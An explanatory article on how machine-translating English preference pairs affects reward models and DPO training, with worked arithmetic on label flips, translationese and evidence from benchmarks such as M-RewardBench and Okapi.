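# Machine-translated preference data and translationese in reward learning

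## Preference data, reward models and translated text

Developers use preference data to teach a language model which answers people like better. The basic unit is the preference pair, a prompt with two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). A developer can use many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then adjust the language model until its answers score higher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an influential early paper, describes how OpenAI used people's rankings of a language model's outputs to train InstructGPT. Evaluators preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

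Most preference data is in English. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes research on reward models as skewed towards English, and *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) calls high-quality preference data "virtually non-existent in many languages." So a developer who wants a reward model for Korean or Swedish often machine-translates English pairs and keeps the labels. This assumes that the better answer in English is still the better one after translation. It also fills the training set with text that differs from what native speakers write, in ways linguists have described since the 1980s.

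### One pair, from label to loss

Suppose a user writes, "My sister is about to buy an old house. What should she look at first?" One answer reads, "The foundation and the roof. If it's got good bones, the rest can wait." The other reads, "The color of the kitchen. Paint is expensive." An annotator marks the first as better. The prompt is written x, the chosen answer y_w (w for "winner") and the rejected answer y_l (l for "loser").

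The annotator has given an order and no scores. To get from one to the other, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden quality r(x, y), and that the probability of an annotator picking y_w over y_l is

σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two equally good answers give 0.5. If the answer about the foundation has a quality of 2.0 and the one about the kitchen has a quality of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82.

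A reward model is a neural network that supplies the r in this formula. Training adjusts it so that the recorded labels become probable, which means making the following loss small, averaged over all pairs:

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the loss is about 0.20. If the scores are reversed, the loss is about 1.70, and training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other. The trained reward model can then score new answers while a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model, called the policy, to produce answers with higher scores.

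Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, trains the policy on the pairs themselves. For one pair the loss is

−log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ).

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, gives the answer y to the prompt x. The reference π_ref is a frozen model, usually the policy before this training. The positive number β controls how closely the policy must stay to the reference. Each term of the form β log(π_θ / π_ref) acts as a reward. It is positive when the policy is more likely than the reference to give that answer, and negative when it is less likely.

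The formula comes from the objective usually used in reinforcement learning from preferences, which is to maximize the reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the known solution of that problem to get r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x), where π is the optimal policy and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Computing Z(x) takes a lot of computation, but it is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

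That subtraction is the most important part of these formulas for translated data, because both losses depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding ten points to both scores changes neither loss. So if translation lowers the quality of both answers by the same amount, the model learns the same thing from the label as it would in English. If translation damages one answer more than the other, the difference also reflects the translation, and the model learns from that too. If the damage is large enough that a competent reader would prefer the answer marked rejected (a label flip), the loss trains the model in the wrong direction.

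Translation can damage one answer in a preference pair more than the other. In the house example above, the good answer relies on the idiom "good bones", while the bad one contains nothing hard to translate. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, report that the translation system OPUS-MT translated "It's got good bones" word for word as *Den har bra ben*, which loses the idiom. They suggest *Den har bra stomme*, roughly "it has a good frame". A Swedish reader would probably still prefer the advice about the foundation, but less strongly.

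### What translation leaves in a text

Linguists use the word "translationese" for the features of wording and structure that distinguish translated text from text first written in the same language. Most of these features are harder to spot than a mistranslated idiom. Kunilovskaya (2026), in *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*, describes translationese as largely independent of translation quality, and adds that a text with no trace of it may border on adaptation, where the writer reworks the message for a new audience.

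Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, groups the features under simplification, normalization and explicitation, plus interference from the source language:

- Interference carries habits of the source language over. English often attaches an adjective to a nearly empty noun, as in "a silly thing happened." The literal Swedish is *en fånig sak hände*, while the idiomatic phrase is *något fånigt hände*, "something silly happened." Kunz and colleagues take this example from Martin Gellerstam's work of 1986.
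- Simplification narrows the vocabulary and flattens the constructions. An English story whose characters stride, trudge and amble may have them all simply walk in translation.
- Explicitation spells out what the original left to the reader. "It rained. We stayed in" becomes the equivalent of "It rained, and therefore we stayed in."
- Normalization makes the text more conventional than its source. Bizzoni, Juzek and colleagues (2020), in *How Human is Machine Translationese*, mention unusual word order that comes out as standard word order, as if "Him I never trusted" became "I never trusted him." *Lost in Translationese* (2023) includes here the failure to reproduce oddities of the source, so a user's clumsy prompt may come out tidier than the user wrote it.

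Interference makes a text more like the source language, while normalization makes it more like the most ordinary form of the target language, so one cannot treat translationese as a single quantity.

Translationese differs between machine and human translations. Bizzoni and colleagues built three translation systems for English and German and compared their output with human translations and simultaneous interpretations of European Parliament speeches. They looked at how predictable the sequence of nouns, verbs and other word classes was, and at how far words stood from the words they grammatically depend on. The systems produced translationese, but without the patterns of the human translators. Kunz and colleagues review work on English and Swedish which found that human translators reorder words and split sentences, while the systems stay close to the source. The difference remains even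 after a person corrects the machine output. Across five translation directions, Toral found the corrected texts simpler, more normalized and more marked by the source language than translations made from scratch by people.

Those comparisons predate translation by large language models, which is better. Kunz and colleagues had OPUS-MT and GPT-5 translate the same 600 sentences from film and television subtitles. The type-token ratio (different words as a share of all words, a rough measure of variety) was 33.0 percent for OPUS-MT, 34.8 for GPT-5 and 35.0 for a human translator. An annotator found GPT-5's version as acceptable as the human one in about 40 percent of cases and better in 6 percent. Because an annotator had picked sentences where OPUS-MT showed translationese, the sample can't be used to estimate how often translationese occurs. Text with a ratio close to the human one can also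 still be distinguishable from human writing. Kunz and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which classifiers told the output of language models from human text almost perfectly.

Human readers are much worse than classifiers at detecting translated text. Kunilovskaya notes that even translation experts struggle to tell translated documents from original ones. In earlier work that she cites, a classifier that used only structure, not the particular words, reached 80.0 percent accuracy on English parliamentary speeches and 88.8 percent on German ones. A native speaker's check of a sample is therefore weak evidence that translated pairs are clean, because the speaker may miss signals that a reward model, which is also a kind of classifier, could learn.

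The signal's effect on training again depends on how much the answers differ in translationese. Kunilovskaya tested whether harder passages pick up more translationese, using professional translation and interpreting between English and German. Difficulty explained only part of the translationese. The best predictors were the complexity of the source sentences and the number of competing ways to translate them. Her translators were human, so extending the result to machines is a guess. But if something similar holds, a long answer full of subordinate clauses will pick up more translationese than a terse answer to the same prompt, and the two amounts will not cancel.

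### Four ways to get pairs in another language

How much translationese ends up in each answer, and who or what judged the answers, depends on how the developer made the pairs.

The simplest way to make preference data in another language is to translate the prompt and both answers from an existing dataset. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) used the NLLB translation model to translate HH-RLHF, an English dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, into nine languages, including Spanish and Igbo. Hong and colleagues translated 86,000 English pairs from five datasets into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. Translated pairs keep their original labels, so whoever labeled them saw only the English text.

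A developer can also translate only the prompts and have a model write new answers in the target language. The new answers then need their own ranking, because the English labels apply to the original answers. In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues translated 10,000 prompts and sampled four answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A reward model scored the four, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected answers. None of the answers were translated, but in some runs they had trained the reward model on the translated pairs, so any effects of translation on the first dataset could carry over to the second through its labels.

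Dang and colleagues translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages and deliberately gave each prompt two kinds of answer. Cohere's Command model wrote one in English, which was then translated with NLLB or a similar system, and the more multilingual Command R+ wrote the other directly in the target language.

Only one answer in each pair was a translation. Cohere's own reward model labelled the pairs and ranked the translation lower in 91 percent of cases. This suited the aim of steering the trained model away from translationese. The traces of translation cannot cancel out, because only one answer has them. The translated answers also came from the weaker multilingual model, so one cannot tell from the labels alone whether the reward model ranked them lower for being translated or for being poorer answers.

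The last method is to collect the preference data entirely in the target language. Speakers write the prompts, people or models write the answers directly in that language, and speakers choose between them. Nothing is translated, so each label applies to the same text the annotator read. Dang and colleagues call human annotation across languages expensive and time-intensive, which largely explains why developers use the other methods.

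### Okapi

*Okapi* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, July 2023) was the first well-known attempt at preference training in many languages. It covered 26 languages, from Russian and Chinese to Nepali and Kannada. Dang and colleagues cite it as an example of training on preference data translated from English, but Lai and colleagues describe a different procedure.

ChatGPT translated 158,000 English instructions and answers, which a language model had generated, into each language. A 7-billion-parameter base model, either BLOOM or LLaMA, was fine-tuned on 52,000 of the translations. The tuned model then wrote several answers in the target language to each of 42,000 further instructions. ChatGPT translated these instructions and answers into English and, in the next turn of the same conversation, ranked the translated answers for correctness, coherence and naturalness. The reward model was trained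 on the original target-language answers, using the rankings of their English translations.

Okapi translated its prompts, but the answers it compared were not themselves translations. ChatGPT was asked to rank English translations of those answers, which makes its judgments of naturalness hard to interpret, because a clumsy Nepali sentence can become a smooth English one. The Nepali text was still in the conversation, and ChatGPT may have taken some account of it, but the prompt asked for a ranking of the translated responses. The original answers could also contain translationese, because the model that wrote them had learned to follow instructions from translated examples.

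Reinforcement learning with these reward models helped a little. For BLOOM, the average over all languages rose from 28.4 to 30.0 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with fine-tuning alone. It rose from 37.7 to 39.5 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and from 26.6 to 26.9 on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge where guessing gives 25. ChatGPT had translated all three tests. Multiple-choice accuracy does not measure how natural the models' Kannada was, and Lai and colleagues trained no reward model on English or natively collected comparisons to show how much their ranking method hurt the results.

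The Okapi models are long out of date. By 2024, Dang and colleagues could point to multilingual models that outperformed them without any preference training. Researchers still use Okapi's comparisons, though. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (July 2026) takes 12,000 samples per language from Okapi for DPO and 16,000 for reward modeling.

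## How translation weakens or reverses a preference label

A preference label records which of two English answers was better, but not by how much. A clumsy translation can undo a narrow preference, and a developer who translates the pair can't tell from the label whether the preference was narrow. The arithmetic below shows how easily this happens, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements.

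### When the two answers lose different amounts

Let g be the quality gap in English on the Bradley-Terry scale, so that g = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l). Suppose translation lowers the quality of the chosen answer by L_w and that of the rejected answer by L_l. The gap after translation is

g − (L_w − L_l).

Equal losses cancel, and the label flips when L_w − L_l is larger than g. A loss can be negative, because translators sometimes improve a text. The label can therefore flip even when the chosen answer loses nothing in translation, if the rejected answer improves by more than g.

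Losses will vary from pair to pair. Assume that L_w and L_l are independent and follow normal distributions with the same mean and the same standard deviation s. Their difference then has mean zero and standard deviation s√2, and the probability of a flip is

Φ(−g / (s√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Take s = 0.5. At g = 1, a gap at which about 73 percent of English annotators would pick the better answer, about 8 percent of labels flip. At g = 0.3, where only about 57 percent of annotators would pick it, 34 percent flip. The advice about the old house had a gap of 1.5, and its label would flip less than 2 percent of the time.

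If chosen answers also lose 0.2 more than rejected ones in translation on average, g − 0.2 replaces g in the formula. The flip rate then rises from 8 to 13 percent at g = 1 and from 34 to 44 percent at g = 0.3. This larger loss is plausible wherever annotators favored long or colorful answers, since translators can make more mistakes in them.

The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic. The same translator handles both answers, and they cover the same subject, so a term mistranslated in one may well be mistranslated in the other. If the two losses have a correlation of 0.8, the flip rate at g = 0.3 falls from 34 to 17 percent. Halving the spread of the errors (s = 0.25) while keeping them independent lowers it only to 20 percent. For preference data, how similarly errors affect the two answers can therefore matter more than how small the errors are, and a quality score that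 rates one translated text at a time doesn't measure that similarity.

### What flipped labels do to training

Suppose that translation flips each label with the same probability ε, whatever the pair is about. If readers of the translated text prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, the labels favor A with probability

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

If the true preference is 90 percent and the flip rate is 10 percent, the labels show a preference of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or 82 percent. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to those labels learns a score difference of log(0.82/0.18), about 1.52, instead of the correct log(0.90/0.10), about 2.20. At the same flip rate, a unanimous preference would appear as 90 percent.

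Rearranging the formula gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so the labels still favor the answer that readers prefer as long as fewer than half of them flip. But flips move the preference closer to an even split, which makes it harder to detect. At a flip rate of 10 percent, the distance from an even split falls to 80 percent of its original size, and a developer needs roughly 1/0.8², or 1.6, times as many pairs to detect a weak preference. At 40 percent, the distance falls to a fifth, and the developer needs about 25 times as many pairs.

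Translation flips some kinds of preference labels more often than others. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 pairs the annotator preferred a funny answer to a plain one, and that in 35 of those 50 the joke no longer works after translation, so the plain answer is now better. Only 3.5 percent of all labels are now wrong, but 70 percent of the labels favoring funny answers are, and a reward model trained on these pairs learns to give high scores to jokes that don't work.

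*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports simulations of both situations, using a known direction in feature space as the true preference. Some runs flip labels at random, and others concentrate the flips on comparisons where a feature unrelated to the true preference is large. When the features were normally distributed, the learned direction remained accurate under both kinds of flips. When the features were skewed, no method recovered the true direction from concentrated flips at a rate of 40 percent. Translation is likely to be a harder case, because humor and idiom are often part of what makes an answer good, whereas the simulated feature was unrelated to quality.

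Finding the flipped labels afterwards is also difficult. In a further simulation, with flips the paper calls clear-cut, two existing detection methods caught nearly all the flips but also flagged many correct labels. Flips made up 30 to 37 percent of the labels flagged by one method and 18 to 22 percent of those flagged by the other. The arithmetic above implies that translation mostly flips close pairs, where a wrong label looks much like an ordinary difference of opinion, so a detector would have less evidence for detecting it.

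### Translators that repair the worse answer

Annotators usually reject an answer for a fault such as a garbled name, a missing step or a rude tone. Translating for fluency may remove that fault. In *Building a Strong Japanese Reward Model on PLaMo*, a blog post from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, Yang describes an attempt to translate preference data in which the translator tended to fix the faults that made a rejected answer worse when it received that answer by itself. Yang doesn't count how often this happened, but research on other kinds of text makes the mechanism plausible.

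A more capable translator may get more idioms right but still be worse for preference data when it corrects the errors that made an answer worse. *LLMs Are Zero-Shot Context-Aware Simultaneous Translators* (2024) describes an automatic English transcript of speech in which "Hezbollah" had become "his bala" and a reference to killing innocent people had become "kill innocence." Llama-3 translated the passage into German with the correct name and with *unschuldige Menschen* ("innocent people"). The older system NLLB-200 kept both mistakes, writing *seine Bala* and *Unschuld* ("innocence"). Llama-3's translation is better for someone listening to a speech, but if a garbled name were the only fault in a rejected answer, the same correction would remove the reason for rejecting it.

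Translation may also alter spelling and grammar. *Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Linguistic-Integrated Reliability Audit* (2026), a paper on scoring students' written answers, warns that machine translation may normalize sentence fragments, nonstandard spelling and switches between languages. It says these changes matter most in short answers, where a single phrase may decide the score. The paper does not measure this effect, but short answers are common in preference data too.

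Translators can also add what a vague answer left out. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), a language model translated "Al's was around the corner" into Italian as "Al's shop was around the corner." Linguists call this explicitation and also find it in human translation. It helps readers, but it would also improve a rejected answer that annotators had marked down for being unclear. The paper gives some evidence that such additions are uncommon. Only 3 of the 59 passages that its detector wrongly flagged as invented text were strictly explicitation.

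The best numbers on this effect are for toxicity. *From One to Many* (2024) describes an experiment that used a small NLLB model to translate 1,000 toxic English comments into several languages, and Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater, to score the results. The scores fell in every language except Portuguese, though part of the fall may come from the rater, which doesn't perform equally well in all languages. The researchers also translated the comments back into English, which allows a comparison within one language. Most scores fell further, but some of the toxicity returned in the comments translated back from Russian. This comparison exaggerates the effect of a single translation because the comments were translated twice. Still, if annotators rejected an answer for being abusive, a translation that makes it less abusive narrows the gap between it and the chosen answer.

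A smaller gap doesn't always make translated examples less effective. The same researchers used toxic and non-toxic examples to steer a language model away from toxic text. Translated examples worked better than examples written in each language, though the researchers had expected the opposite. One steering method cut toxicity by 44 percent with translated examples and 38 percent with original ones, and another cut it by 32 and 28 percent. However, the researchers think the most likely explanation is that Perspective API may have suited the translated examples because it was trained largely on comments translated from English.

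### Damage to one answer only

The "good bones" example showed that translation can damage the chosen answer and leave the rejected one intact. Newer translation systems still make such errors. Kunz and colleagues found that the most common error in their Swedish dataset was a shift in the situational or emotional meaning of a phrase. In one sentence about something fading, OPUS-MT used *bleknar* ("turns pale"), which is odd but understandable. GPT-5 used *tonar*, which can refer to music fading but also to engaging in something, and the annotators judged that it conveyed the opposite of the original. An answer that depends on such a phrase would lose its point.

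Translation can also break code and formulas, where a single wrong character is enough to cause an error. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) used Google Translate to translate RewardBench, an English test for reward models, into 23 languages. It removed items on topics such as library documentation and Excel functions because machine translation couldn't handle them well enough. *PluraMath* (2026), a multilingual mathematics test, instructs native speakers checking the translations to restore any broken LaTeX, the notation used to type formulas, to match the English source, and to change any translated words inside formulas back into English. If one answer in a preference pair works through a formula and the other explains the idea in plain words, only the first can break in this way.

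Large language models introduce translation faults that older systems didn't have. *PosIR* (2026), a test of document search, reports that stray openings, refusals and repetition recurred when a model translated its texts. Its developers compiled a list of 118 unwanted opening patterns. Yang had to discard an entire Japanese translation of a reward-model test because the translator, gpt-oss, had leaked its chain of thought (the working that a model writes out before its answer) into the text. Such text can make a good answer look absurd, and it may appear in only one of the two answers being compared.

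Safety data contains a lot of text that a cautious model won't translate. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that language models with safety training declined to translate some toxic inputs. In a typical safety pair, the chosen answer declines a dangerous request and the rejected answer complies. If the translator refuses to translate the rejected answer and a script saves its reply as the translation, the pair now contains two refusals, one marked better than the other. Training on this pair would teach a reward model to prefer one refusal over another, rather than refusal over compliance. Fine-tuning the model for translation can prevent this. In the languages checked, a fine-tuned model produced no refusals on a sample of the texts that the original model had refused.

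Translation sometimes erases the difference between two texts. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from a Slovenian version of MMLU, where the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" both became *Ni napačno, ni napačno* ("Not wrong, not wrong"). In *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning, a few items still had two identical solutions after native speakers had corrected the machine translations.

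These are multiple-choice tests, but translation would cause a similar problem in preference pairs. If it makes the two answers identical, a reward model gives them the same score whatever its parameters, so the pair has no effect on training. A nearly identical pair does more harm, because the label still marks one answer as better. Training can only fit the label by rewarding whatever small difference remains, which might be a comma or a trace of the translator's style.

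Inconsistent terms can damage an answer even when each sentence reads well. The collection that contains the Slovenian case also has a Danish version of a law question in which a plot of land measures "200 acres" at first and "200 hektar" later, which makes it about two and a half times larger. In a French medical question from the same collection, a 14-year-old boy with breast growth becomes a female patient partway through, which changes the diagnosis. If the prompt in a preference pair says acres and one answer says hectares, a reader will judge that answer wrong even though the English answer was right.

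Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, trace many such mismatches to translating questions and answers separately. They give a Ukrainian example from HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a short description. The description, of a girl doing a high jump, breaks off after the word "We." Three of the endings correctly continue with a verb. The fourth, which is the right answer, adds a second "we," so the whole reads roughly "We then we see a replay." Someone choosing by how natural the endings sound would have a reason to avoid the right answer that they wouldn't have in English.

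### Prompts that lose their point

Translation can spoil a pair without harming either answer if the task in the prompt depends on English. Gureja and colleagues therefore removed RewardBench items whose prompts relied on English letters, words or grammar. The general part of their translated test has 2,869 items per language, about 4 percent fewer than the 2,985 in the original, including the coding items. That percentage measures how many items the researchers thought unsuitable, not how many labels would have flipped, and their examples show why the two differ.

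One prompt asks for two rhymes for "Moon." The chosen answer is "Soon, Loon" and the rejected answer is "Clone, June, Nore, Tune." In Spanish, "moon" is *luna*, "soon" is *pronto* and "loon" is *colimbo*, so neither answer contains a rhyme after translation. A Spanish reader might still prefer the chosen answer because it has two words, as the prompt requested. The label still holds, but for a reason that has little to do with rhyme, and a reward model would learn from it to treat *pronto* as an acceptable rhyme for *luna*.

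Another item asks for help with the grammar of a sentence that includes the words "the vibes, and the food were exquisite." Both answers remove the comma after "vibes," but only the chosen answer explains why. If a translator leaves the comma out of the prompt, the chosen answer explains the removal of a comma that was never there, while the rejected answer returns the already correct sentence without comment. Many readers would then prefer the rejected answer, so the label is reversed even if the translator renders both answers faithfully.

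The prompt in the third example is a request for a new language whose words mix letters and digits, such as "IL9op." The label would probably still be correct after translation, because the chosen answer offers a way to begin, while the rejected one only restates the request, which would be unhelpful in any language.

### Translating the pair together

Many of these faults arise because each piece of text is translated without the others as context. Preferred Networks had this problem while building a Japanese version of RewardBench-2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Yang first had each prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer translated in a separate call. In one item, the "bastard" in "bastard princess" became *wagamama* ("selfish") in one place and *basutā* (the English word "buster" in Japanese script) in another. Both versions read fluently, and Yang notes that no automated check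 would have caught them. When the whole item was translated in a single call, the translator used *shiseiji* ("illegitimate child") throughout.

Yang then translated the same RewardBench-2 items both field by field and as whole items, and scored the results with five reward models that had trained on neither version. All five were more accurate on the items translated whole, by about three points on average. That is a sizable effect for a change in how the text is divided for translation. By comparison, Gureja and colleagues gained one to three points on their test by replacing NLLB with Google Translate, a better translator.

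Given the arithmetic at the start, translating both answers together might help preserve the preference label. A translator that sees both answers is more likely to render a term the same way in each, so its mistakes tend to lower the quality of both by the same amount. It can also see that a fault in one answer is absent from the other, which may make it less likely to correct the fault.

Yang concludes that whole-item translation preserved the preference signal, while field-by-field translation removed part of it. The result is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. A reward model is accurate on an item when it scores the answer marked chosen above the other, and the translator could have made that easier by widening the gap between the two answers beyond what it was in English. This would be especially likely if the translator could see which answer was marked chosen, because it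 might then polish that answer and leave the other rough. Yang doesn't say whether the combined prompt included the labels or always put the chosen answer first, which would reveal the choice almost as well. The blog post lists the gap between the answers among the things a translation has to preserve, and a translator given that instruction would have to know or guess which answer was supposed to be worse.

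This kind of leak can also occur without translation between languages. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), a language model turns steps of formal reasoning into ordinary English, using a prompt that labels each step as correct or erroneous. When the output will be used as input for a reward model, the prompt also includes an instruction to avoid words that would reveal the label, including "mistake" and "invalid" but also more neutral words such as "assumes" and "depends."

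A translation can leak an item's answer through grammar, without involving the label. Yukhymenko and colleagues describe a Ukrainian item that asks whether a bed or a blanket escaped being ruined by wine. The Ukrainian verb and the word for bed are both neuter, while the word for blanket is feminine, so the grammar reveals the answer. A model could therefore get this item right more often in Ukrainian than in English, but that would not show that the translation is faithful.

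Yang's other results faintly suggest that the Japanese items may have become easier. A 72-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA averaged 82.6 percent across three whole-item translations, exactly its score in English. Preferred Networks' model reached 82.9 percent in Japanese and 80.9 in English. Gureja and colleagues, by contrast, found that every reward model they tested did worse on translated items than on the English originals. The NVIDIA model may just be good at Japanese, and Preferred Networks' model had trained on Japanese data from one of the three translators, which tends to raise scores on that translator's test items. But a widened gap would also produce equal or better scores after translation.

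The finding comes from a company's blog post about its own product, and Yang doesn't mention having bilingual readers compare the two translations. All five reward models agreed, which supports the finding, but they scored the same items in the same two translations, so they would also have agreed if the whole-item version had exaggerated the differences. The comparison covers only test items. Yang translated the training data as whole items but didn't train a second model on field-by-field translations for comparison.

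A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between the explanations. A developer could translate whole items with the answers in random order and no labels, then translate them again with the labels swapped. If the three-point difference remains without labels, the translator wasn't relying on them. If accuracy drops when the labels are swapped, the translator has been changing the text to fit the labels.

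## How often labels survive translation

A researcher can count flipped labels directly by showing native readers the translated pairs without the labels and seeing which answers they pick. Gureja and colleagues did this on a small scale for M-RewardBench, their 23-language version of RewardBench.

### What native speakers chose

Speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish read a translated prompt with its two answers in random order and picked the better answer. Gureja and colleagues compared these choices with the English labels before and after cleaning up the benchmark. The last column of the table is a calculation explained below.

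| Language | Agreement before (%) | Agreement after (%) | Most that removing items could give (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1 | 94.2 | 87.5 |
| Indonesian | 86.7 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
| Spanish | 80.0 | 98.0 | 83.2 |

Gureja and colleagues don't report how many pairs or annotators these figures are based on. An appendix describes an internal check in which co-authors who were native or expert speakers of Indonesian and Spanish judged 50 random items. The Spanish figures would fit a sample of 50, with 40 and then 49 matches. The Indonesian figures don't fit, at least for a single annotator, because 43 matches would be 86 percent and 44 would be 88. If the Spanish sample did have 50 items, the 95 percent confidence interval around the first figure is about 67 to 89 percent.

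Gureja and colleagues conclude that their process preserved the preferred answers. They attribute most disagreements to annotation errors in the Safety category, where an annotator chose a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. One Indonesian item in the appendix is a question about what happens if someone deliberately takes a lot of sleeping pills. The chosen answer is a refusal to discuss it, and the rejected answer is a warning about serious complications and even death. Many English readers would also prefer the warning, so a disagreement here may have nothing to do with translation.

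The label isn't obviously an error either. It follows a rule about what the Safety category tests, and a reader who picks the better answer may not know that rule. In their limitations section, Gureja and colleagues describe some of the disagreements in the appendix as "preference inversion" and link them to cultural preferences.

### Labels changed after a conversation

Between the two measurements, Gureja and colleagues removed unsuitable items, talked to the annotators, and updated what they call the gold labels to reflect what the Safety items test. It isn't clear whether they changed the annotators' labels or the benchmark's, but either change turns a disagreement into an agreement.

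The changed labels probably account for most of the improvement. The cleanup removed about 4 percent of RewardBench. Even if every removed item had been a disagreement, Spanish agreement would have risen only from 80 to about 83 percent, as the last column of the table shows, but it rose to 98 percent. This assumes the sample lost items at the same rate as the whole benchmark, but that assumption would have to be very far off to explain the difference.

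The correction is reasonable, because the original choice of an annotator who misunderstood the task doesn't show whether the translated pair still supports its label. But revisiting only the disagreements can raise agreement and never lower it, because annotators who matched the label by luck or by misreading an answer keep the match. Annotators may also change their answers on close calls when they discuss them with the benchmark's makers. A second group of annotators who knew the Safety rule from the start but not the labels would have given a more trustworthy figure. The figures from before the cleanup probably make translation look worse than it was, and the later figures probably make it look better than it was.

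Gureja and colleagues' check also had no English control, so it doesn't show how often English speakers, given the same instructions and the original pairs, would have matched the labels. If that rate were also 80 percent, the first Spanish result would be no evidence of damage from translation.

### Why lower accuracy doesn't count flips

Reward models provide far more data than three groups of annotators, and they usually score lower on translated items. The scores can fall because translation made some labels wrong or because the model performs less well in the target language, so the drop alone does not show how many labels are wrong.

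Suppose that a model picks the better answer on a share a of the items whose labels are sound, and that translation has flipped a share f of the labels. On a flipped item, the model gets credit only when it picks the worse answer. If it is equally good at both kinds of item, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f.

With a = 0.85 and f = 0.05, this comes to 0.8075 + 0.0075 = 0.815, so a model that scored 85 percent in English would appear to have lost 3.5 points. A second model that chose correctly on 81.5 percent of the translated items would get the same score if no labels had flipped.

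The formula assumes that flips are independent of how hard an item is. This is doubtful, because translation mostly flips close pairs, and models are also less accurate on close pairs. Suppose the model picks the better answer on 85 percent of the items whose labels survive translation but on only 60 percent of the flipped ones. Its measured accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.8275, which is 2.25 points below 85 percent, instead of the 3.5 points the formula gives. If the model guessed at random on the flipped items, reversing their labels would on average not change its score.

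The flip rates implied by the human check depend heavily on how often English speakers would match the original labels, which is unknown because the check had no English control. If they would match 90 percent, which is only a guess, the formula and the first round of results imply flip rates of about 12.5 percent for Spanish, 7 percent for Hindi and 4 percent for Indonesian.

Comparing many models on the same items helps more, because a flipped label is wrong for all of them. In M-RewardBench's Chat category, the reward model URM Llama 3.1 8B lost 20.8 points between English and the average of the other languages, while Gemma 2 9B, used as an LLM judge, lost 0.58 points. Flips could cause a 20.8-point loss only if they affected more than a fifth of the labels, and Gemma would then have lost far more than it did, so most of URM's loss must come from the model. If Gemma was right on 90 percent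 of the English Chat items and judged just as well in translation, its loss corresponds to a flip rate of about 0.7 percent.

All ten of the best models lost accuracy after translation in Chat-Hard, where the better answer is harder to identify, by 1.1 to 11.6 points. Translation should flip the most labels there because the paired answers are close in quality, but a model with a weak grasp of Hindi would also struggle most there. In Safety, Llama 3 70B gained 2.9 points after translation. Flipped labels can't raise the score of a model that is usually right, so something else affected the scores, and it could also be masking the effect of flips in other results.

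*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on pairs of answers about images. Gemini-3-Pro translated each question together with both answers into 24 languages, using a prompt that called the answers only Response 1 and Response 2. GPT-5 picked the right answer 81.7 percent of the time in English and 81.3 percent on average over all 25 languages. If GPT-5 judges equally well in every language, the formula gives a flip rate of about 0.6 percent. That estimate is rough, since GPT-5 scored 0.8 points higher in Dutch than in English, a bigger difference than the 0.4 points the estimate is based on.

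Labels on pairs about images probably survive translation unusually well. In one example, the worse answer describes a bench with the inscription "WATSON BOWL" that isn't in the picture. That error is still an error in French, even if the translation is clumsy. A preference for a warmer or funnier answer doesn't rest on a fact that stays the same in translation.

### Better and worse translators

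Researchers can also translate the same English items with a different system. When Gureja and colleagues replaced NLLB with Google Translate, the best score among ten reward models rose from 81.2 to 83.5 percent. If flipped labels caused the whole difference, NLLB's flip rate was about 3.4 percentage points higher than Google's. But the score could also have risen because Google's translations were easier for the models to process.

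Gureja and colleagues did not compare either version with human translations, though they suppose Google Translate comes close to human quality. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) nevertheless describes the benchmark as professionally translated by people in every language. Anyone who relies on that description may blame the models for Google Translate's errors.

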